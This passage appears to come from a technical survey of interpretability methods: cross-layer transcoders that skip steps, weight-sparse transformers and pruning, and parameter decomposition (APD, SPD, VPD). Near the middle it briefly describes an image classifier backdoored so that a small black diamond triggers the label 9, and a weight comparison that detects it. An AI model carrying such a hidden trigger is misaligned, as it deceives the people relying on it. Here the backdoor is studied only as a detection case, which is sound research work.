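When *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, the first layer computes *e* = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and *f* = ReLU(−3) = 0, so the first XOR is true. It also computes *g* = 0 and *h* = 1, so the second XOR is true. The second layer then computes ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the whole expression is true. If *d* were −1 instead, *h* and the answer would both be 0.

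This is a multi-step circuit. If a researcher cuts the path between the layers, the second layer receives zeros for *e* to *h* and outputs ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features at each layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both kinds reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly.

The cross-layer transcoder did so without a single active feature in the second layer. In the first layer, about two features were active on a typical input, and only eight of the 32 were ever active. Four of these correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four each detect that one XOR is false and cancel the matching intermediate values. Together, the eight features work as a lookup table. A graph of them would show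 the answer coming straight from *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with no link from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to *i*.

The per-layer transcoder kept the second step. Its second-layer encoder reads only the directions that hold *e* to *h*, and it is active only when both XORs are true. Its loss didn't strictly require this, because *a* to *d* are still in the stream at the second layer. Four features, each active on one of the inputs that make both XORs true, would have been just as sparse. But a per-layer transcoder does at least need an active second-layer feature whenever that layer writes something.

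### Why the loss favours the shortcut

Some features must be active at the first layer anyway to reconstruct what that layer writes. The question is what downside there is to letting them write to later layers too.

A penalty that counts active features does not increase when a cross-layer feature skips steps the model takes. The cross-layer transcoders that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma 3 have this kind of penalty, which penalises deviations from a target number of active features.

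Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's decoder vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers, the joined vector has length √*N*. One feature that writes to nine layers therefore counts as 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer would count as 9.

The tanh function further reduces the penalty for extra decoders. If the activation and the penalty's constant *c* are both 1, the penalty is λ tanh(1), or 0.76λ, for a feature that writes to one layer and λ tanh(2), or 0.96λ, for a feature that writes to four. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 3.05λ.

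A shallow network often needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same function. If ten XORs were joined by AND, for example, the expression would be true for 1,024 inputs, and a table would need an entry for each, while the original design would need only 21 neurons. This difference does not by itself push training towards the real steps, because the penalty applies to features that are active on a given input, and only one of the table's entries would be active at a time. The size of the dictionary limits the table instead.

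Case B shows the same incentive in a smaller circuit, where layer 1 writes *m* = ReLU(*x*) and layer 2 writes ReLU(*m* − 1). Suppose *x* is always 0 or 5 in the training data. A single feature at layer 1 can then match both layers exactly by writing 5 to layer 1 and 4 to layer 2 when *x* is 5. With *c* = 1, its penalty is about 1.00λ, compared with about 2.00λ for two features that follow the real steps.

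If *x* varies continuously, one feature can no longer produce both ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 1), but two features at layer 1 can, one for each function. These two have the same activations and the same penalty as the correct pair, so the loss doesn't favor the correct pair. When *x* = 5, setting *m* to 0 between the layers lowers the model's output from 4 to 0, while both shortcuts still give 4.

### Signs of skipping in language models

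The true circuits in a real model aren't known, so the researchers tested two predictions of their argument. One is that a cross-layer transcoder should have more active features in early layers, where features can write to the most layers. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each transcoder had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 (the first layer) often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which the researchers trained jointly to keep the comparison fair, had similar numbers of active features across layers.

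The other prediction is that graphs should rely more heavily on early features. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction, layer by layer. The prompts were memorised texts, sentences the researchers had written and sentences from the internet. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose roughly linearly across the layers. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The number of prompts is 60 in the study's text but 45 in the plot's caption.

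Both results fit the argument, but neither shows that steps are missing. A cross-layer transcoder that correctly merged every repeated or amplified feature would also have more active features in early layers, because later layers would not need their own copies. Its graphs would attribute to the early layer everything that later layers added by amplification.

Another weakness of the Gemma comparison is that different groups trained the two sets of transcoders with different methods. Hugging Face user sjgerstner listed the average number of active features in the sparsest of DeepMind's per-layer Gemma transcoders, which was 76 at layer 0 and 88 at layer 10 but only 5 at layer 11. The number of active features in per-layer dictionaries can evidently vary widely between layers for reasons unrelated to skipping. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence because its two dictionaries had the same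 training setup.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the decoders of two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. Features that didn't resemble a neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in layers after the one they read. In late layers, a group of features that did resemble neurons had only about half of theirs in later layers. Most features therefore write mainly to later layers, though this partly reflects how many later layers there are. A feature that reads at the 19th of 26 layers and writes equally to that layer and the seven after it would have 87.5% of its squared length beyond its own layer. But in the CLIP transcoders that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained, image patches relied mainly on same-layer features.

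### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The most concrete disagreement concerns a passage that Gemma 2 2B has memorised from the MIT licence, a standard software licence. The passage grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies, and the researchers asked how the model predicts "sell" after "and/or".

Per-layer transcoders show two groups of features in late layers. One raises the scores of "sell", "sold", "selling" and related words. The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and raises the scores of verbs in that form. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even in a memorised text, and a few features specific to the licence supply the right word.

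The cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. It also has a feature for "sell" and its variants, and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active on all text. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the features for lists of present-tense verbs.

To check that the missing features were not just part of the memorised sequence, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing such lists and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and on none of the 20 without. When the researchers steered the features with a strength of −0.7, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a made-up licence also shifted the prediction towards forms such as "publishing"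 and "printing".

This is good evidence that the direction controls the form of the verb in Gemma and that its effect extends beyond the MIT licence, but weaker evidence about how Gemma normally produces "sell". Setting a direction to a new value shows what later layers do with it, but not that the model needed it to produce the memorised word. The features also stayed inactive on nine of the 20 prompts where they should have responded.

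### Whether the missing step matters

The researchers accept that the per-layer account could be wrong. Gemma might retrieve the licence from a shallow lookup table, in which case the cross-layer transcoder's account would be correct and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Olah's absolute-value network showed that per-layer transcoders can produce such artifacts, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many per-layer transcoder features change from one training run to the next. When the two tools disagree, at least one of them is therefore misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

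They also concede that a network with 16 possible inputs may not represent real models, where a complete table could be infeasible. But a transcoder can still mislead if it covers only the combinations that are common in its training data, and even per-layer transcoders memorise individual cases of addition.

One reader objected that a single MLP layer can compute the hand-built function, so a one-layer account could be faithful. Georg Lange, one of the study's researchers, replied that no one-layer account can be faithful, because the real circuit has two separate steps. He agreed that a one-layer account can reconstruct the outputs perfectly, but said the tool is meant to show how the original model solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange answered that the example was meant to show this kind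 of omission, which the sparsity loss encourages, and said more case studies were on the way.

Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the idea and thought it might be related to cross-layer transcoders' poor performance on memorised sequences, which the researchers had not been able to explain. But he considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no choice of numbers would distinguish them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that, for cross-layer transcoders, matching outputs is a behavioural test and can support only those conclusions about the original model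 that behaviour can distinguish.

A simple table for the toy network can be written as a one-step formula for *i* that adds four units, one for each true input. The unit for the example input, ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3), outputs 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. The formula agrees with the network on every input between −1 and 1, including the 16 training inputs, so new inputs can distinguish the two only outside that range. For example, with *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network outputs 1 and the formula gives 0.

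Intervening on the network reveals a difference between it and the formula, even on the training inputs. If a researcher erases *h* before the second layer uses it, the network's answer on the example input changes from 1 to 0, but the formula still gives 1. The missing step therefore matters for predicting the effects of editing the network, even though it makes no difference when predicting the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

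### Tests for a skipped step

The researchers suggest first counting the active features in each layer and comparing the counts with those from per-layer transcoders for the same model. A strong imbalance is a reason to look further, but it isn't conclusive, as the uneven Gemma transcoders show. Comparing the two kinds of graph for one prompt can also reveal discrepancies, as it did with the licence.

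A more direct check is to ablate neurons in an intermediate layer. If the output changes but the transcoder has no features contributing from that layer, the explanation may be missing something. Even this check can't distinguish a skipped step from cross-layer superposition (case A), where layer 2 also matters but the features may all be at layer 1.

To tell case A from case B, the researchers recommend cutting only the connection between the layers for the feature in question. They also propose checking whether the earlier layer's result and the later layer's output lie in largely different directions, which would rule out plain amplification. They ran the cut in their toy network, where every value has its own direction, but not in GPT-2 or Gemma.

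### Remedies

The researchers think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoders across layers, instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes to *N* layers would then count as *N* rather than √*N*, the same as *N* separate features.

Before the study, Lindsey and colleagues had already used separate lengths in their 2024 crosscoders, partly to make the loss comparable with that of single-layer autoencoders. They noted that the joined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model. According to a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread on comparing two models with a crosscoder, separate lengths encourage features that belong to only one of the models. For the same reason, they might encourage features that belong to only one layer.

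Jakob Hansen has since tried the separate lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 language models. He saw little change in the spread of active features across layers. The decoders' lengths also varied more, which made it harder to set the constant inside the tanh function.

The tanh may explain why so little changed. If it is applied to the summed length, a feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of tanh(4), or 1.00λ, instead of 0.96λ. That is still far below the 3.05λ for four separate features. The penalty would grow in proportion to the number of layers only if tanh were applied to each layer separately or dropped. Even then, in case B with a continuous *x*, two features at layer 1 would have exactly the same penalty as the correct pair. Hansen's result also covers only the spread of active features, so it doesn't show whether the circuits became more or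 less faithful.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent jumps from the start of a deep model to the end in one step, and it would save compute. In a model with 80 layers, features that can write to every later layer need decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, while a limit of five layers per feature reduces this to about 400. But a shortcut can still fit within the limit. Case B and the XOR network each have two layers, so a limit of two would permit the whole shortcut.

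Lindsey and colleagues tested crosscoders with layer windows of different widths to save compute. The loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, and no width was especially efficient. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. They did not measure whether narrower windows preserved more of the model's steps.

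Initialisation may also matter. McDougall and colleagues initialised their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, and treated a later feature as a duplicate if it read what an earlier one wrote. In case B, this could discard the feature for the second step. Training might restore it, but a penalty on the number of active features would not favour doing so.

The researchers also consider penalising an uneven spread of active features, but this could force a transcoder to create features for a layer that does very little. A more direct approach would reward features whose activations track those of real neurons in each layer. Nobody seems to have tried this with cross-layer transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski tested related ideas on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. In one version, each feature had a parent neuron and could be active only when that neuron was among the layer's most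 active. This raised the unexplained share of the layer's output by only 0.026. In another, they rewarded features for resembling combinations of up to four neurons. This raised the unexplained share by 0.018 and made the model's predictions somewhat less accurate, but the transcoder responded to small changes in the input more like the layer itself did.

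## Models trained to be interpretable from the start

At Level 4, researchers train a new model whose own components are easier to understand. This avoids approximating a model that nobody designed to be readable, as transcoders and other dictionaries do. Because these dictionaries are approximations, two of them can lead to different explanations of how the same model works.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary, dense model, each neuron is connected to every dimension of the residual stream. A neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons or dimensions.

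### Forcing weights to zero

The researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero.

They also limited activations so that about a quarter of the values at each point in a layer are nonzero. A separate dense table scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow each other.

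### Pruning the model to a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node in these circuits is one neuron, one dimension of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one dimension that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

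The search learns a mask that keeps or deletes each node. A deleted node is fixed at its average activation over the pretraining data, which is called mean ablation. The mask is trained to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

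In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
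3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It copies the sign to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Like case B, it has multiple steps, and every step belongs to an actual component of the model.

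### Predictions from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far, and applies a threshold to the average to classify the list as flat or nested. Making a nested list longer should therefore cause the model to treat it as flat, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40.

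The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also caused the sparse model to make an error, as expected from the circuit. These are better tests of the explanation than its score on the original task, because the researchers didn't use long lists or such comments to find the circuit.

In the same circuit, two attention layers write to the dimension that holds the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues suspected that the later layer only amplifies the earlier one. To test this, they replaced the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier layer's. The model's loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution, and they concluded that cross-layer superposition was unlikely.

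That test can't rule out case A, in which layer 2 always writes two thirds as much as layer 1 but never reads layer 1's output. A linear function of that output would still replace layer 2 perfectly. The researchers also found that one head in the later layer runs essentially the same circuit as the earlier layer, while another copies the earlier result. The model therefore seems to combine something like case A with amplification. Sparse weights make such a mechanism easier to see, but it can still span more than one layer.

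### Smaller circuits at a high price

A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives it smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant reduces both circuit size and loss, because the connections can be arranged in more ways. Longer training also lowered the pretraining loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

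Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that a chip's fastest units multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into those blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in these units but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues think that better software could help but that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

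They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

Small circuits also take effort to understand. The researchers interpreted three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

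### A circuit of which model?

A circuit found at Level 4 describes only the new model. The string-closing circuit doesn't show how GPT-4, or even a small dense model trained on the same code, closes a string. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to pretrain a new model is a downside, but they accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

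The findings would still be useful for existing models if sparse and dense models learned similar circuits, and there is some evidence that they do. Tokens that are hard for sparse models tend to be hard for dense ones, and the correlation is about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starts. The long-list attack also works on dense models. But both results compare only the models' behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes.

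Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs, with between 0% and 90% of the weights set to zero. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, type of component and role in the task, and compared the ten most important groups in a dense model with those in a 75% sparse one. On problems both models solved, the overlap (the share of groups in either list that were in both) was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random, weighted by importance.

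The attention heads' apparently much better overlap of 0.666 came largely from how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked them by their order in the model. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. A researcher therefore can't assume that a circuit from a sparse model has a counterpart in the same place in a dense one. The two models may still use the same algorithm, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and different heads may do the same job in each model.

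### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention layer and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back.

The training adds three requirements to ordinary language modelling:

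- Each encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and each decoder has to do the reverse.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the output has to match the dense model's.
- The output also has to match if the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

These requirements restore much of the tie to the original network that is missing at Level 4. The hybrid runs tie the sparse model's output to the dense model's, as at Level 3. Translating activations at every layer also ties the two models' intermediate results together, which is close to Level 2. In case B, for example, the decoder after layer 1 has to recover *m*, so the sparse model generally can't leave *m* out.

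However, meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that the sparse model computes the output the same way as the dense model. In case A, the sparse model could compute all of ReLU(*x*) at layer 1 and do nothing at layer 2. If the decoder after layer 1 multiplied the result by 0.6 and the decoder after layer 2 left it unchanged, the bridged model would meet every requirement exactly and reproduce the 60 to 40 split. But if a researcher erased layer 1's contribution from the dense model at *x* = 5, the real layer 2 would still write 2, while the encoder would pass a zero to the sparse model and the translated output would be 0. The bridged model would therefore represent case A as amplification, with layer 2 scaling up layer 1's output.

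The evidence that bridges work comes from two steering experiments with four-layer models. In one, the researchers used a double-quoted string and set a single channel of the sparse model to the value it has for a single-quoted string. They translated that change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of a single quote rose steeply. In the other, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

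Both results suggest that the dense model uses the direction found through the bridge, but they don't show that it computes the kind of quote in the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers also picked the two channels by hand, and they call the work preliminary. A full sparse copy of a frontier model would cost too much, so they suggest training bridged models only on narrow kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

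### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit may be a false explanation even of the sparse model itself. Drori (2026) repeated the original work three months later in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero parameters, and the dense model had 1.4 million.

In the first of three tasks, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, it completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", and the pronoun has to match the name that appears first. In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

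The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the pronoun tasks, and two of the three did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they misrepresented the models they came from.

Drori turned the first task into a nonsense one, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

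In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, but it leaves out how the full model finds the name.

Pruning can change what a node represents. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another separates questions from statements only after pruning.

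Pruned circuits can behave differently from the full model on new prompts. For the second task, Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the rule based on the second name.

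### How a search can create a mechanism

Pruning can produce these results because it removes nodes selectively. Suppose four nodes change the score of "is" by +3, −3, +2 and −2, with no net effect. A search that keeps the two positive nodes and deletes the others raises the score by 5. The remaining nodes and weights all come from the original network, but the behaviour appears only after the deletions.

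Normalisation can let a pruned model get the same result as the full model from fewer nodes. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 in the right direction, and the model then divides the stream by its size, which is 10. The result is 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and the stream shrinks to a size of 1, the result is still 0.1. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts, this made circuits from a larger model more accurate but those from a smaller model less accurate, so fixing the divisor doesn't solve the whole problem.

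Gao and colleagues recognised that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They would prefer one in which a deleted node can take any value it has on ordinary text, but found this much harder to satisfy. They defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than it helps. That is reasonable for deletions chosen at random, but a search selects for deletions that help.

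Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages, so the replication does not directly test the original circuits. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the simplest task. One reader was surprised by the difference in size because they had generally found the opposite, but thought the changes in what nodes and attention patterns did were a very clear demonstration.

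Another reader had seen similar problems when pruning graphs made with parameter decomposition, and proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate in order to maximize the loss. In the four-node example, the adversary could leave the two negative nodes in place, and the false circuit would fail. The adversary needs limits, or it could also break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

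Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. A circuit extracted from a model trained to be interpretable can still be unfaithful.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without pruning. They removed one weight from a model, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. One rule covers the Python keywords "import" and "from".

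They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover almost nothing. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all tokens.

The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights with a rule that worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

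| Model | Weights | Share with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a general language model | Dense | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to understand, because changing one weight leaves the rest of the model intact, so a search has little room to produce a mechanism the model doesn't have. Still, most nonzero weights failed, and a rule describes when a weight matters rather than what it computes. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have meanings that no such rule can express.

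### Other designs

Researchers can restrict other parts of a model instead of its weights. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups such designs under five principles, including sparse activations, separate modules and functions that people can inspect directly.

The small language model that Korznikov and colleagues built to test transcoders limits how many neurons can be active at once. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when neurons are active, it scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Sparse activations also seem to require a smaller increase in model size than sparse weights. A formula fitted to 35 models predicts that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. On 14 of 15 prompts,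 circuits of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave its prediction. But the researchers found these circuits by searching for neurons to keep and setting the rest to zero, so Drori's criticism may also apply to them.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, restrict the kind of function a layer can compute. Their MLP layers have the form

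*y* = *D*(*Lx* ⊙ *Rx*),

where *L*, *R* and *D* are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the model only multiplies and adds, its output is a polynomial in its input. A researcher can therefore check from the weights alone whether two models compute the same function on every possible input. For example, one neuron that computes (2*x*)(3*x*) and another that computes (*x*)(6*x*) both give 6*x*².

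Comparing weights can expose behaviour that ordinary test data never triggers. In one test, an image classifier had been trained to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on clean images missed the change, while the weight comparison detected it and linked it to the output for 9. But the method by design doesn't account for how a model divides a computation among neurons or layers, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. Using it to compare a single component with its proposed replacement would test component faithfulness on all inputs instead of a sample. The largest demonstration so far is on a two-layer language model.

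In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), attention layers write to one stream and MLP layers to another, so a researcher always knows which kind of layer wrote a value. The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. In the recommended version with six heads, each restricted matrix controls this exchange with a table of 36 numbers, whereas an ordinary matrix of the same size would have about 266,000 weights.

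In small models, this restriction raised the loss by 2.5%, and separating the heads completely, including in the MLP layers, raised it by 7.9%. Both increases are relative to a model that already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3.5%. The recommended version keeps ordinary dense MLP layers, whose neurons can still respond to several concepts.

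The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a layer of explicit concepts just before the output, and every prediction must pass through it. This ties the last step of the computation to the concepts, but does not show how the transformer below computes them.

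## Splitting the weights themselves

Training with sparse weights makes a model easier to interpret, but it produces a new model. Parameter decomposition instead splits an existing model's weights into pieces that add up to the originals. Ideally, each piece does one job, so only a few pieces matter for any given input.

Overlapping teams of researchers have developed three versions of the method. They call the pieces parameter components or subcomponents, but a piece doesn't have to match any component of the architecture.

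### From APD to SPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. They treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and wrote it as a sum of vectors of the same length. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each vector contributed to the output. They kept the *k* vectors that contributed most and trained these to reproduce the output on their own. They also added a penalty that favoured vectors spanning few directions and few layers.

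APD was tested on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network stores five concepts in two dimensions, so its weight matrix should split into five pieces. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can find at most two pieces in a matrix of that shape. APD found all five, and their directions were almost exactly right, but they were about 11% too short.

Another network computes 100 functions of the form *x* + ReLU(*x*) with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers. APD found vectors that each compute one function using neurons in both layers, though some vectors mixed two functions. This is much like case A, where two layers together compute ReLU(*x*).

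APD was hard to use on larger networks. Each vector is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 of them for a network with 28 million weights would need 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on *k*, which is unknown in advance for a real model, and gradients often predict the effect of removing a part poorly.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with all three problems. Their version, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. They trained small networks to predict which pieces each input needs, instead of fixing *k* and relying on gradients. They checked these predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

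SPD recovered the five concepts with almost no shrinkage. It also corrected an APD result from a one-layer version of the 100-function network. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream into about 100 pieces, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that nearly always act together, so the matrix seems to work as a single block. The researchers attribute APD's result to a badly chosen *k*.

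A third test shows the effect of the removal requirement. It uses the same layer as before, which multiplies a two-dimensional vector holding three overlapping concepts by 5. Three rank-one pieces, one for each concept, can sum exactly to the layer's matrix. But when only the first concept is present, its piece supplies two thirds of the output, and the pieces for the two absent concepts supply the rest. Removing those two changes the output, so all three pieces count as necessary. Splitting the matrix by concept therefore makes the description longer, because two pieces can produce the same output.

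The researchers put an identity layer, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the five-concept network. SPD correctly split this layer into two pieces. A transcoder could keep lowering its loss on such a layer by adding increasingly specific features. APD failed on this network.

### VPD step by step

When researchers applied SPD to language models, they could, with enough searching, find sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which includes this search in training.

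VPD starts by writing each weight matrix *W* as

*W* = Σ *u*_c *v*_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term *u*_c *v*_cᵀ is a rank-one piece that multiplies *u*_c by the dot product of the input and *v*_c. For example, with *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2), an input of (3, 7) gives an output of (0, 6). There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The leftover Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces, so the full sum is exact by definition.

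A second network then reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay whole, while a researcher should be able to remove any amount of a piece with importance 0. The leftover always has importance 0.

Next, the training procedure multiplies each piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*,

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.4 can therefore end up anywhere between 40% and 100% of its full strength. The altered model processes the text, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the original model's.

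The procedure chooses *r* in two ways, at random and by searching for the values that do the most damage. Searching can produce a much larger change in the output than choosing at random. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each shift a token's score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing each piece with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.16. Removing only the 500 that push it down raises it by 5.

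An unlimited search would be too strict, because circuits in superposition always interfere with each other slightly, and a search could exploit this noise even in a correct decomposition. The researchers therefore make the search use the same values of *r* for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so it has to find removals that do damage across many texts.

The complete loss has five terms.

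| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under the most damaging removals found |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random removals |
| Importance | High importance values, so that few pieces count as necessary |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many inputs |
| Leftover | The size of Δ |

The frequency term, which is new in VPD, discourages pieces that combine two unrelated functions. Without it, a piece important at 200 positions adds as much to the loss as two pieces important at 100 positions each. The new term multiplies the number of positions, *s*, by log₂(1 + *s*). This gives about 1,530 for the single piece and 1,332 for the pair, so splitting the piece lowers the loss.

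It doesn't always succeed. Some pieces still seemed to have two roles, depending on whether the input pointed along *v* or against it.

### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues use a sham decomposition to explain why they require this. It has one piece for each training text, a made-up set of weights that gives the right output on that text and is marked as important only there. A last piece, never marked as important, makes the pieces sum to the original weights. Using only the important piece always gives the right output, yet the decomposition is a lookup table of the data that can be built without looking inside the model.

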